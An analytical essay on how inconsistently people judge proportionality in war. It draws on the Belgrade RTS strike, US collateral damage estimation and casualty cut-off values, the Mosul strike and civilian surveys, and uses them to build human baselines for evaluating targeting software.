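# Measuring how inconsistently people judge proportionality in war, as a baseline for evaluating machines

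## What the proportionality rule asks a person to judge

The proportionality rule in the law of war prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. It applies to attacks on lawful military targets, and a separate rule bans deliberate attacks on civilians. Expected civilian harm means the civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects that the attacker can foresee, regardless of the actual outcome. Commanders apply the rule daily, mostly out of public view. NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade is one of the better documented cases.

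At 2.20 in the morning on 23 April 1999, during its air campaign over Kosovo, NATO bombed the central studio of RTS, the Serbian state broadcaster. The strike killed between 10 and 17 civilians. NATO officials argued that civilian broadcasting and military communications in Yugoslavia shared relays and cables, so the strike would weaken the army's command network. They also called the station part of a propaganda machine. NATO did not expect to silence it for long. General Wesley Clark, then the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, later said NATO knew there would be other ways of getting Serbian television, "but we thought it was a good move to strike it". Broadcasts reportedly resumed within hours.

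In 2000 a committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. It first asked whether the studio was a military objective. The committee thought it was, because it was part of the command network, though propaganda alone would probably not have been reason enough. It then asked whether the civilian deaths were disproportionate, and found them high but not "clearly disproportionate". That finding depended heavily on which military advantage the committee counted. It weighed the deaths against the advantage of attacking the whole command network, which included many other targets. A reader who weighs them only against interrupting broadcasts for a few hours may well reach the opposite conclusion without disputing any facts about the bombing.

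### The text of the rule

States adopted the treaty wording in 1977 as part of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries, property damage or a combination of these that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 sets out duties for the people who plan and carry out attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and refrain from launching an attack if they expect excessive harm. They must also call off or suspend an attack already under way if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. So a planner judges proportionality days ahead, using the available intelligence, and a pilot may have to judge it again in seconds.

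The United States never joined the protocol, but the rule also exists as custom, which binds states whether or not they signed. Neither the treaty nor custom defines "excessive", and the word's history does not help much. Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, recorded a two-day discussion among about 20 military, academic and government experts, organized by the International Committee of the Red Cross and Université Laval in Quebec in 2016. One expert recalled that a Dutch scholar, Frits Kalshoven, had proposed "excessive" at the drafting conference when states wanted a word other than "proportionate", and that the delegates kept it without much debate. Henderson and Reece (2021), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, complain that the treaties leave key terms undefined and that courts have not defined them either.

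Criminal trials use a second, stricter wording. Under article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a person commits a war crime by intentionally launching an attack while knowing that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct overall military advantage" that the attacker foresees. The words "clearly" and "overall" were added to the 1977 text, and *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* argues that the drafters did this on purpose, to set a higher threshold for the crime. An attack can therefore break the rule without being a war crime. The experts in Quebec agreed that the test under the law of war itself is only whether harm is excessive, and that narrow readings of the crime should not be used to narrow the rule.

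In practice, people sometimes use the wording of the crime to describe the rule. The committee on the NATO bombing used "clearly disproportionate" when it assessed the attack on the Belgrade studio, which was natural for people advising a prosecutor. But Georgetown Law's *Introduction to IHL Series* (2026), a primer for general readers, also explains the ordinary rule as a ban on harm that is "clearly disproportionate". This is a problem for anyone collecting human judgments, because two people may hold the same view of a strike and give different answers if one has the crime in mind and the other the rule.

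### Two predictions and a weighing

The rule looks like one question, but a person who applies it has to do three separate things.

One task is to predict the civilian harm. In Belgrade that meant estimating how many people would be in a television building in the middle of the night, which depended in part on whether anyone had told them to leave. The evidence about warnings is muddled. NATO officials reportedly told Amnesty International that they gave no specific warning because it would have endangered the pilots. But employers of Western journalists reportedly told them to stay away, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, blamed Yugoslav officials for leaving staff inside a building they knew was a target.

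The attacker also has to predict the military advantage, meaning how the strike will affect the enemy's operations and for how long. This depends heavily on context. The Quebec experts agreed that destroying a tank can be worth more in one war than in another, and that the value of killing an enemy commander depends on factors such as how easily the enemy can replace him. A test case that describes the target but not the war around it therefore omits information needed to judge the advantage.

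The person must then decide whether the predicted harm is excessive in relation to the predicted advantage. The committee on the NATO bombing listed four questions this involves, and the list still fairly describes where people disagree: what relative values to give the advantage and the harm, what to include in each total, what period and area to consider, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own forces in order to spare civilians. The Quebec experts made some progress on how to value harm. Nearly all held that every civilian life counts the same, and they agreed that lives count for more than property. They split over whether very serious damage to property could ever outweigh a single life.

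Investigators can check both predictions against what happened. They can count the dead, at least roughly, and compare the count with the estimate. Advantage is harder to check, because they have to work out what the enemy would have managed without the strike, but there is still some evidence, such as the station's return to the air within hours. Each forecast is a judgment of probability, so the result of a single strike is little evidence of whether it was sound. Results from many strikes, though, will show if a forecaster is usually too optimistic.

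No event can show whether someone weighed civilian harm against military advantage correctly. Suppose two officers both expect a planned strike to kill 12 civilians and cut a command network for one day. Let L be the largest number of civilian deaths that an officer would accept for that advantage. (This is a simplification, since injuries and damage count too.) The first officer's L is 5, so he judges the strike excessive, while the second officer's L is 20, so he does not. The strike goes ahead and does what both officers predicted, but they still disagree about whether it was excessive. Better intelligence would not have resolved this, because L is a judgment about how much harm to accept rather than a prediction.

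Some legal writers seem to reverse this split. Gisel mentions the view that estimates of harm and advantage are subjective while the finding of excess is objective, because it rests on what a reasonable person would conclude. "Objective" here means that a judge can hold the commander to a standard other than the commander's own opinion. The property that matters for building a test is whether events after the strike will show which answer was right, and a finding can be objective in the legal sense without having that property.

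### The reasonable military commander

The committee on the NATO bombing proposed the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as that outside standard. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to put the same relative values on military advantage and harm to civilians. It also did not expect commanders with different doctrines, combat experience and national histories to agree in close cases. But it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many other cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

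Three years later the tribunal's judges reworded the test slightly in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the trial of the Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. They asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's situation, making sensible use of the available information, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. This version doesn't mention a commander, but whoever applies it must still judge the attack from the attacker's position.

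Proportionality must be judged from the attacker's position, without hindsight. The judges pointed out that the rule refers to harm "expected" and advantage "anticipated", not to the results. They applied this to the shelling of a crowd in which half of the victims turned out to be soldiers. By Gisel's account of the judgment, the crowd held about 200 civilians and an unknown but "significant" number of off-duty, unarmed soldiers. The attack was still unlawful because whoever planned it had to expect excessive civilian casualties. For the same reason, a commander is protected if a careful estimate turns out badly wrong. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* likewise ties the advantage to what the perpetrator could foresee at the time. A fair test case therefore gives the respondent the information available before the strike and withholds the death toll.

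Some experts object to using the commander as the standard. Michael Bothe, a German international lawyer whom Gisel cites, found the standard unsatisfactory unless one defines the commander "in more civilian terms". One expert in Quebec wanted to drop the military figure from the rule, which they saw as an import from criminal law. Several others wanted to keep it because the people who must apply the rule are soldiers with military training. The dispute matters for measurement because its outcome determines whose answers count as evidence of what the standard requires.

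### How much disagreement the law allows

The standard gives firm answers at the extremes. The committee's examples were bombing a refugee camp because the refugees knit socks for soldiers, which the rule forbids, and bombing an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs a nearby field, which it allows. Israel's High Court gave the example of a sniper on a porch, according to JURIST's *Israel high court rules some targeted killings legal* (2006). Soldiers may shoot at him even if a passer-by might get hurt, but they may not bomb the building from the air and hit scores of residents. The court wrote that the hard cases lie between these extremes. Military manuals are not much help with those cases, since most of their examples are as clear-cut as the refugee camp.

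The Quebec experts discussed a hard case in which an attack would kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of the Islamic State group, and two junior commanders. It would also kill around 15 civilians, destroy the house they were all in and damage a nearby school. The expert who raised the case thought it had no straight answer. Another wondered whether this showed that the law was too imprecise. Most thought the law could work well while leaving commanders some room for judgment. Several said that commanders who weigh military advantage and civilian harm differently are not necessarily unreasonable, so long as they share a sense of the outer limit.

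If they are right, the rule allows a range of lawful answers, and two people who disagree within that range can both be applying the law correctly. Approving the refugee camp strike is an error, but either approving or refusing the al-Baghdadi strike may be correct.

The Red Cross commentary on the protocol offers one serious argument for a narrower range, though probably not a decisive one. It advises that where there is reason for hesitation, the interests of the civilian population should prevail. Read strictly, this would decide every hard case against the attack and give test-builders a correct answer for each. But people also differ over which cases are doubtful, so the disagreement would move to cases on the border between clear and doubtful.

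Courts have not clearly defined the limits of proportionality either. In the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the tribunal's trial judges found the shelling of a Croatian Serb leader's apartment disproportionate. The appeals judges objected that this finding did not rest on a concrete assessment of the military advantage, and they overturned the judgment, with two judges dissenting. Evidence is also scarce because, as Georgetown Law notes, proving a violation requires knowing what the commander knew, which armed forces rarely disclose. The Quebec experts believed that technologically advanced militaries hold many records of such decisions, but they could not agree on whether states should ever publish them.

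Variation between officers can be harmful even within the range of judgments the law tolerates. If one duty officer would approve a strike and the next would refuse it, whether the people in the building live depends on who is on shift. An army may reasonably want less variation than the law allows.

### Bias, noise, labels and human baselines

Armed forces now use software that helps select and assess targets. Anyone who claims that such software judges proportionality as well as people do needs a measure of how people judge it.

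Four terms are necessary for that, and the sale of a house is enough to explain them. Five estate agents estimate what a house will fetch: 290,000, 310,000, 320,000, 330,000 and 350,000 euros. It sells for 300,000. Their average guess was 320,000, so as a group they were 20,000 too high. That is **bias**, the average error of a set of judgments in one direction. They also differed from one another by as much as 60,000 over the same house, and that is **noise**, unwanted variation among judgments of the same case. Now somebody builds a program that prices houses. To score it on this one they compare its guess with 300,000, which is the **label**, the answer attached to a test case. And to find out whether the program is any good they compare its misses with those of the agents, who were off by 24,000 on average. The agents' record is the **human baseline**, the measured human performance or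 behaviour with which one compares a machine. (A real one would need many houses.)

The same five agents then judge whether the kitchen is ugly. Three say yes and two say no. Their answers are still enough to measure noise, but we can't measure bias, because no sale will reveal whether the kitchen is truly ugly. Any label has to come from people, and someone must decide whether "ugly" is the right one when two of the five agents disagree. The human baseline now describes what agents tend to answer and can no longer show how often they are right.

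A forecast of civilian deaths can be checked against the number of people who died, but outside the obvious cases there is no similar way to check a judgment about whether the expected deaths were excessive compared with the military advantage. For the strike on the Belgrade studio, the count of 10 to 17 dead could serve as a label for a forecast. A label of "not excessive" would only record the view of one committee working for a prosecutor.

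## Estimating civilian harm before a strike and checking the estimate afterwards

The US military has a written procedure, called collateral damage estimation (CDE), for predicting how many civilians a planned strike will hurt. Two versions are public. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, combined two earlier directives. In their 2015 revision, which has the same title, the Joint Chiefs describe the method as "simple and repeatable" and require every command to apply it consistently. The US military has therefore already tried to make one part of the proportionality judgment, the forecast of civilian harm, more consistent.

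### From the no-strike list to the fifth level

Long before any particular strike, regional commands draw up a no-strike list of places their forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship. Analysts sort these places into a more sensitive and a less sensitive category. The Joint Staff's briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) puts ordinary housing, markets and buildings of unknown function in the less sensitive category. A place on the list can lose its protection. If fighters store weapons in a school, for example, a commander may approve the school as a target.

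Before any strike, planners have to answer five questions, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff list in this order:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or serious environmental dangers within reach of the weapon?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties do the planners expect?
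5. Are the effects excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Analysts work towards the answers through five levels of assessment. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target, large enough to allow for the weapon missing slightly. If no civilian object lies inside the area, the result is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. If one does, the result is "high" and the analyst moves up a level, with more restrictions on the weapon and usually a smaller hazard area.

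| Level | What the analyst asks | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this a valid, identified target, and could any conventional US weapon endanger civilians near it? | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Would guided weapons, taken as a class, endanger them? | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | Would this particular weapon endanger them? | That weapon, used in the way the analyst assumed |
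| 4 | Would it still do so with tighter restrictions, given how the nearby buildings are built? | That weapon with those restrictions |
| 5 | How many civilian casualties should the commander expect? | A strike within the casualty limit, sometimes only at certain hours |

A "low" result still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, it means a person standing unprotected in the open, just outside the hazard area, has a less than 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth level, the measure changes to damage to buildings, with a limit of 1 percent. It changes because civilians are assumed to be indoors, since nobody can predict where passers-by will be. Analysts are still supposed to allow for people outdoors when intelligence makes their presence predictable, as with a parade or a football match.

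Analysts can use physics to calculate how far fragments fly, but someone had to decide that a 10 percent chance of wounding a bystander is acceptable and a 15 percent chance is not. Even this mostly technical part of the procedure therefore contains a value judgment. It produces no disagreement between analysts because the choice was made once, for everybody.

Some targets go to the fifth level whatever weapon planners choose. These include dual-use targets, which serve both a military and a civilian purpose. The Joint Chiefs give media centres as an example, so the Belgrade television studio would probably have been classed as dual-use under the 2015 rules. Planners would then have had to count everyone inside as a civilian unless they had more specific intelligence.

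### The casualty estimate

At the fifth level, analysts multiply three numbers for each building or open space in danger:

expected casualties = affected area × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The affected area is the floor space of the building, counting every storey, times the fraction of it that lies inside the hazard area. Analysts estimate that fraction to the nearest 5 percent. The number of people per unit of area comes from a table for the country or region, with a row for each type of building and columns for day, night and special events. (American analysts count people per 1,000 square feet, but the formula works the same way in metric units.)

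The casualty factor is 0.25 for people in a building that only the outer half of the hazard area touches, and 1.0 for everyone else, including people outdoors and people inside a dual-use target. The analyst adds up the results, includes any human shields and any casualties that specialists expect from hazards such as toxic smoke, and rounds up to a whole number.

In an invented example, a block of flats with 800 square metres of floor space stands near a military target. Half of that space lies in the outer part of the hazard area, so the affected area is 400 square metres. The table gives 5 people per 100 square metres by day and 10 by night.

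By day: 400/100 × 5 × 0.25 = 5 expected casualties.

By night: 400/100 × 10 × 0.25 = 10 expected casualties.

Now suppose the campaign's orders set a limit of 5. An estimate equal to the limit still counts as "low", so the daytime strike is low and the night-time strike is not. The analyst would report the target as low with the restriction "day attack only".

This result is fragile. If the analyst had used a daytime density of 6 people per 100 square metres, the daytime estimate would be 6, and the strike would exceed the limit at any hour. Even a density of 5.1 would be enough, because the analyst has to round 5.1 up to 6. The same would happen if the analyst judged that 55 percent of the building lay inside the hazard area instead of 50 percent, because the daytime figure would be 5.5, which also rounds up to 6. The casualty factor can change the estimate most. If one corner of the building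 reaches into the inner half of the hazard area, the factor changes from 0.25 to 1.0, and the estimate rises from 5 to 20 by day and from 10 to 40 by night. A difference of a metre or two in reading the photograph can therefore change the estimate more than doubling the population would.

Two trained analysts could easily differ on such details. The density table has separate rows for middle-class houses, houses in poor districts and blocks of flats, and it isn't always obvious from the air which row applies. If analysts have recent observations of who comes and goes, they may use those instead of the table. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also let analysts base the analysis on either the nearest building or the weakest one, and acknowledge that this choice can raise or lower the estimate. They ask analysts to stick to one technique and to tell the commander what they assumed.

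It is also somewhat unclear whether the final number includes injuries. The question in the Joint Staff briefing is how many civilians the attack will injure or kill, but people who discuss the limits often talk only about deaths. Anyone who scores such forecasts has to settle this first. Suppose an analyst predicts five casualties and the strike kills two people and injures three. The forecast was exactly right if it covered injuries, and too high by three if it covered only deaths.

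The number also depends on who counts as a civilian. Under the 2015 procedure, analysts leave out voluntary human shields, people who deliberately stand in the way of an attack, because the US military regards them as taking part in the fighting. They count people the enemy forced or tricked into being there, and people whose reasons are unknown. An analyst who sees 20 people on a bridge may therefore predict 20 casualties or none, depending on whether those people are legally classified as voluntary shields.

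### What a casualty cut-off value settles

The limit of 5 in the example is a casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Military documents call it the NCV, short for non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. Under the 2015 procedure, the president or the secretary of defense could set it for an operation, and regional commanders could set their own if neither did. If the daytime and nighttime estimates were both above the cut-off, the strike needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated that power.

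The fifth question in the procedure is whether the effects are excessive and whether a higher commander needs to decide. The Joint Chiefs of Staff omit the first part when they repeat the question in their explanation of the casualty estimate. The estimate and the cut-off together determine only who must decide, and that person must still judge whether the harm is excessive. With a cut-off of five, three expected deaths may be excessive if the target is a single parked truck, and eight may be lawful if the target is important enough.

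A cut-off also reduces disagreement less than one might expect. In the earlier example, two officers both expected a strike to kill 12 civilians, but one would accept at most 5 deaths for the advantage on offer and the other 20. If the cut-off is 15, each may decide alone, and the first rejects the strike while the second approves it. If it is 10, the second officer must ask a superior, whose limit may be different again. The first officer never asks, because he has already rejected the strike. The cut-off therefore adds a second check only when an officer wants to attack.

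The trade newspaper Defense Daily traced the history of these values in 2021, relying largely on Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer. By Gersten's account, the idea grew out of the first night of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, when a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because four unidentified people were around Omar. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Commanders later wanted a number agreed in advance, so that a lawyer could not halt a strike on the spot if the expected deaths were below it. The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30.

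Gersten later became a deputy commander in the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. He recalled that the cut-off depended on the target, and that Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30 while a low-level commander typically had zero. Whoever set those values had evidently considered military advantage too, at least roughly. When Gersten expected to exceed the limit, he phoned General Lloyd Austin, who then led US forces in the Middle East, sometimes in the middle of the night, and asked for a value of 15. Gersten said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best.

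That is one officer's memory of his own requests. It may mean that the higher authority was not much of a check, or that Gersten only called when he had a strong case. Either way, Gersten says he ended up making the judgment himself, although he was meant to need permission.

The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018 and removed them from its procedure. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful". Gersten objected that a fixed number cannot allow for the confusion and speed of combat. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thought a value of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave the enemy time to commit atrocities.

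Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought that cut-offs had at least forced commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths were acceptable before entering a new conflict. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to better outcomes for civilians. He may well be right, but this is hard to establish because commanders could have chosen low cut-offs for places where the fighting was lighter and fewer civilians would have died anyway.

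Anyone using old strike decisions as test cases needs to know which cut-off was in force. A junior officer who approved a strike with four expected deaths may have judged four deaths acceptable, or he may only have checked that the number was below a limit of five, without being asked to weigh it further. Version 3160.01C of the procedure, which dropped the cut-offs, is classified, so outsiders can't see what replaced them at the fifth level.

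### Whether the estimates come true

Calibration would mean checking the estimates against the results of many past strikes, as weather services routinely do with their forecasts.

A 2010 study for the Joint Staff recommended using real-world data to check the procedure for estimating civilian harm. A 2018 follow-up, co-written by Larry Lewis of the research organization CNA, found that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data", as Defense Daily reported in early 2021. The follow-up allowed for error in either direction. Correcting forecasts that were too low would protect civilians, while forecasts that were too high would mean commanders were turning down strikes they could have carried out.

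The rules for making the estimate don't show whether it is too high or too low overall, because they create errors in both directions. The tables of hazard distances use rounded-up values and the population figures assume that places are as full as they normally get, which raises the estimate. But the estimate also leaves out some possible harm, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude malfunctioning weapons, passing vehicles and pedestrians, and secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off a weapons store. They also warn commanders not to treat the figure as a precise casualty count.

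The Pentagon responded to the calls for calibration by saying it wasn't practical. Its spokesman said that civilian casualties have many causes, including what the enemy does, so nobody could isolate how much a particular tool had reduced them. This objection seems to be about measuring how many lives a tool has saved, which is difficult because it requires knowing what would have happened without the tool. Calibration only requires comparing forecasts with casualty counts, for example to see whether strikes expected to cause five casualties tend to cause five. Lewis told Defense Daily that such statistics were practical and necessary, given the differences researchers had already seen between predicted and actual harm.

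The count of actual deaths is harder to get than the estimate. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting officer who became an adviser to the Dutch organization PAX, said that the US military stopped its ground investigations in 2015 and after that never checked anticipated deaths against actual deaths. He also thought that old census data had biased the models. His team had used it for population figures when he worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

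By 2019 the US military required the use of a program called DCiDE to estimate collateral damage. Trained analysts entered the details of a strike into the program. The Pentagon had released no information on how well it worked, and when Defense Daily asked Lewis whether it had helped to reduce civilian casualties, he replied, "we don't really have an answer".

### A strike without an estimate

On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a building in western Mosul to kill two Islamic State snipers on its second floor. More than 100 civilians died. The US investigation concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State fighters had planted there.

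Nobody made even an informal estimate just before the strike. Iraqi soldiers were within 65 metres of the building, the officers involved considered the snipers an immediate threat, and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. But bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the command had received conflicting information about the level of risk to civilians. The general who approved the attack did not know that more than 100 people were in the building. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, wrote that if the general had known, his assessment of proportionality "would have been drastically different" and he would have refused to approve the strike.

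If Isler is right, nobody in the chain of command thought that two snipers were worth 100 civilian lives, and the failure was in predicting the harm. John Emery, who has written about the ethics of these estimates, called the strike disproportionate. He argued that the harm was foreseeable because the military's own earlier assessment and the logic of urban warfare both indicated a high risk. Emery and Isler appear to disagree much more about what the general should have expected than about how many deaths would have been excessive.

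A calibration study that included only strikes with a formal estimate would leave out Mosul. In fast-moving situations, pilots, forward observers and the controllers who direct air strikes can make a quick verbal estimate instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded form of the procedure with a higher risk. A low rate of civilian harm in strikes that staff planned for days would therefore be weak evidence about the rate in strikes approved within minutes.

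A formal estimate might not have helped much in Mosul, though, because the procedure does not cover secondary explosions, and a table of typical population densities is unlikely to give a figure as high as 100 people for one building.

### Misidentified targets and uncounted deaths

The Joint Chiefs mention in a footnote that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. This seriously limits the estimate, because the calculation begins after someone has decided that the target is military, and the analyst then counts the civilians around it. If a family lives in what the planners believe is a command post, the estimate may cover the neighbours and leave out the family. The 2015 revision also clarified that identifying the target is not primarily the job of the analyst who makes the estimate.

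Misidentified targets can distort a comparison between expected and actual civilian deaths. Suppose planners carry out 100 strikes and expect two civilian deaths in each, or 200 in total. In 95 strikes they have the right target and exactly two civilians die, for a total of 190 deaths. In the other five they mistake a family home for a military building and ten civilians die each time, adding 50 deaths. The true total is 240, so the forecasts were too low by 40, even though they were exactly right whenever the planners had the right target.

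Suppose the military records everyone who died in the five homes as a fighter. The official civilian death toll drops to 190, and the forecasts look slightly too high. If investigators then miss half of those deaths because they never visit the sites, they count only 95. The forecasts are now more than double the count, and someone might recommend loosening a procedure that actually underestimated the harm.

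The official figures for 2025 have some of these weaknesses. In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, attributed 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries in that year to its operations. All of them came from three air strikes in Yemen:

| Date in 2025 | Place | Killed | Injured |
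|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| 28 April | Saada | 68 | 47 |

(For the strike on Saada, the department's text gives the two numbers the other way round. The totals only add up with 68 killed.)

The units involved visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses for any of the three. They relied on intelligence, imagery and public reports because the area was contested. Another 15 incidents in Yemen were still under assessment in February 2026. The entries don't give how many casualties planners expected, so readers can't compare forecast and outcome for any of these strikes. The department's account of Yemen also omits the total number of strikes, which is needed to work out how often a strike harmed civilians.

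An incident enters the official count only if the military concludes that it "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. This standard is reasonable for a single case, but it can distort a total. If ten incidents each had a 40 percent chance of having killed one civilian, the expected number of deaths would be four, but the official count would be zero. The count can also be too high, since an incident with a 60 percent chance counts in full. But missing evidence, which is common when nobody can visit the site, probably makes the threshold harder to reach.

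Counts also change years later. The same document added eight deaths and 14 injuries from a January 2018 operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, after an assessment that did include interviews and site visits. It also added a teenage boy to the count for an April 2018 air strike near El Burr, Somalia, where the command had previously acknowledged two victims, a woman and a child. The command reopened that case because civil society groups sent new information. Anyone who had scored a forecast for El Burr against the earlier count of two would have used the wrong number.

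### Changes since 2018

In December 2023 the Pentagon adopted a general policy on civilian harm, which gave commands standard methods for assessing harm after a strike. This could have helped with calibration, since assessments that follow one method are easier to compare. But the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) shows that the centre coordinating this work went from about 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The department also ended a project to build a shared data platform for civilian harm, and work on a repository of such information stalled. A calibration study would have needed something like that repository. At the end of the fiscal year, the department had not made a final decision about the future of the wider programme.

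That same year, the centre's staff built a prototype AI assistant to help officers analyse information about civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, it cut the time one staff section needed to validate such information by 97 percent. This figure does not show whether the validated information was more accurate.

### The disagreement that remains

A common procedure can remove a good deal of noise from the forecast, because everybody starts from the same tables and multiplies the same three numbers. Otherwise, each officer would have to guess how far the blast reaches and how many people live in a block of flats. Analysts learn the method on a standard course, which took 40 hours in 2009, and must pass two exams to qualify.

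Analysts' estimates will still vary somewhat, because they must judge which row of the table fits a building and how much of the building is in danger. The military could measure this variation without counting the dead, by giving 20 qualified analysts the same photographs of a target and comparing their estimates. If the estimates ranged from 5 to 20, as they could in the example of the block of flats, whether a general or the president had to approve the strike might depend on which analyst made the estimate.

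Analysts could agree and still be wrong. If all 20 used the old Iraqi census figures that worried Garlasco, they could produce identical estimates with the same error. The estimates would have no noise but would still be biased, and only a count of the casualties could reveal that bias.

The procedure also does not make people agree on how many deaths a given military advantage can justify, but it suggests a way to study that disagreement separately. In real operations, one commander may approve a strike that another refuses simply because they were given different casualty estimates, and an outsider could easily mistake this for a difference in values. A researcher can prevent this confusion by writing the forecast into the case, so that all respondents start from the same expected deaths and the same advantage, as the two officers did.

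## Choosing whose judgments to collect and how to ask for them

Writing the forecast into the case removes one source of confusion, but the researcher still has to decide who will answer, what else the case should say, and whether to ask for a yes or no, a rating, or a number. A badly worded case can make people look divided when they agree on how much harm an advantage justifies, and a badly chosen question can hide disagreement.

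### Whether only commanders can answer

At least two online surveys have asked members of the public whether imaginary attacks were proportionate. Respondents were told the target and the number of civilians harmed, then answered yes or no. In *Surveying Proportionality*, an article for the legal website Just Security, the law professors Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen objected to nearly everything about these surveys. They thought the only reasonable answer was "I need more information". A commander would know how the target fits into the campaign, which weapons are available, when civilians come and go, and whether there will be another chance to strike.

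The professors also complained that the surveys invited people to judge attacks by their results, although the rule concerns what the commander expected, and that the questions never used the word "excessive". They argued that most respondents would have no experience of military operations, so their answers could not show what a reasonable commander would do. They feared that commanders who expect the public to judge them by the number of dead might stop taking the law seriously, and that an enemy would gain a reason to surround itself with civilians.

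Janina Dill, an Oxford political scientist who had written one of the surveys, replied in *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*. She agreed that real decisions involve far more context. But once an officer has considered it all, someone must still decide how much loss of life the military advantage justifies, and she had left the context out to measure that decision alone. She thought the decision drew on basic moral commitments and was not a technical military judgment. In some armed forces, civilian politicians make it. She also thought citizens of a democracy could not leave all the moral responsibility to the soldiers who fight in their name.

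The critics have the better argument about hindsight, at least for anyone building a test. Dill deliberately asked people to judge the results of attacks, because civilians usually encounter war through its results, and she said she was not asking whether the attacker's decision was reasonable. Her survey can therefore show what the public tolerates, but it does not collect judgments under the proportionality rule.

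Dill seems to be right about the weighing, though. A shopkeeper cannot estimate how long the loss of a radio mast will hamper a brigade, but if the case states how long, an officer loses most of his advantage over her. He may still understand better what a day without radio means, so the case should explain that too. Restricting the survey to professionals would not produce agreement, since the Israel Democracy Institute reports that experts and army officers could not agree on how many casualties are excessive.

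A sensible compromise is to give officers and civilians the same cases and analyze their answers separately. Suppose every officer would accept up to 20 deaths for some military advantage, and every civilian would accept up to 5. The members of each group agree perfectly with one another, but if a researcher asks about 12 deaths and pools the answers, the split will reflect only the share of officers in the sample.

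The panel's political makeup needs the same care, because it will affect the average judgment. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) reports six studies in Israel and the United States in which people on the right consistently accepted more civilian deaths than people on the left. The gap appeared with both real enemies and invented countries, and whether participants belonged to the attacking side or were only observers.

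### What civilians have answered

Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (2021), tested how 3,000 US citizens weigh civilian deaths against military gain. They described an American invasion of an invented country, Esor, and showed each person five pairs of possible air attacks. The attacks varied at random in their target, their contribution to victory, the expected civilian deaths and those civilians' part in the war. Respondents chose one attack from each pair and then rated both from 1 to 7.

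People were about 31 percentage points less likely to choose an attack when its expected deaths rose from at most two to at least 2,000, and about 20 points more likely to choose it when its contribution to victory rose from insignificant to crucial. So they cared about both deaths and military benefit, although nobody had mentioned the law to them.

Dill and Schubiger nonetheless found no clear sign that respondents followed the proportionality rule. They reasoned that, if people followed it, civilian deaths should count less against an attack that contributes more to victory, and the data showed no clear effect of this kind. This is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems, because a respondent who adds a fixed amount for advantage and subtracts a fixed amount for deaths would not show the effect but would still accept more deaths for a more valuable target. The respondents also had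 to pick one attack from each pair, even though the rule may forbid both.

The same people then compared strategies for the whole war. Raising casualties among US troops from 200 to 20,000 cut support by about 20 points, roughly as much as raising casualties among Esor's civilians from 3,000 to 3 million. If a case doesn't mention the danger to the attacker's own soldiers, respondents have to guess about something that matters a great deal to them.

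People who have suffered such attacks are harder to reach. For *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality*, Dill interviewed 87 Afghans in Kabul who had been injured or lost relatives in attacks they attributed to the international coalition. They all lived in one of two camps for displaced people, and Dill did not try to estimate what Afghans in general thought. Seventy believed the harm was unintentional. Of those, 51 thought the coalition could have avoided it by taking more care, while 17 thought it probably or definitely could not have. Ten of the 17 did not blame the attacker at all, compared with 14 of the 51.

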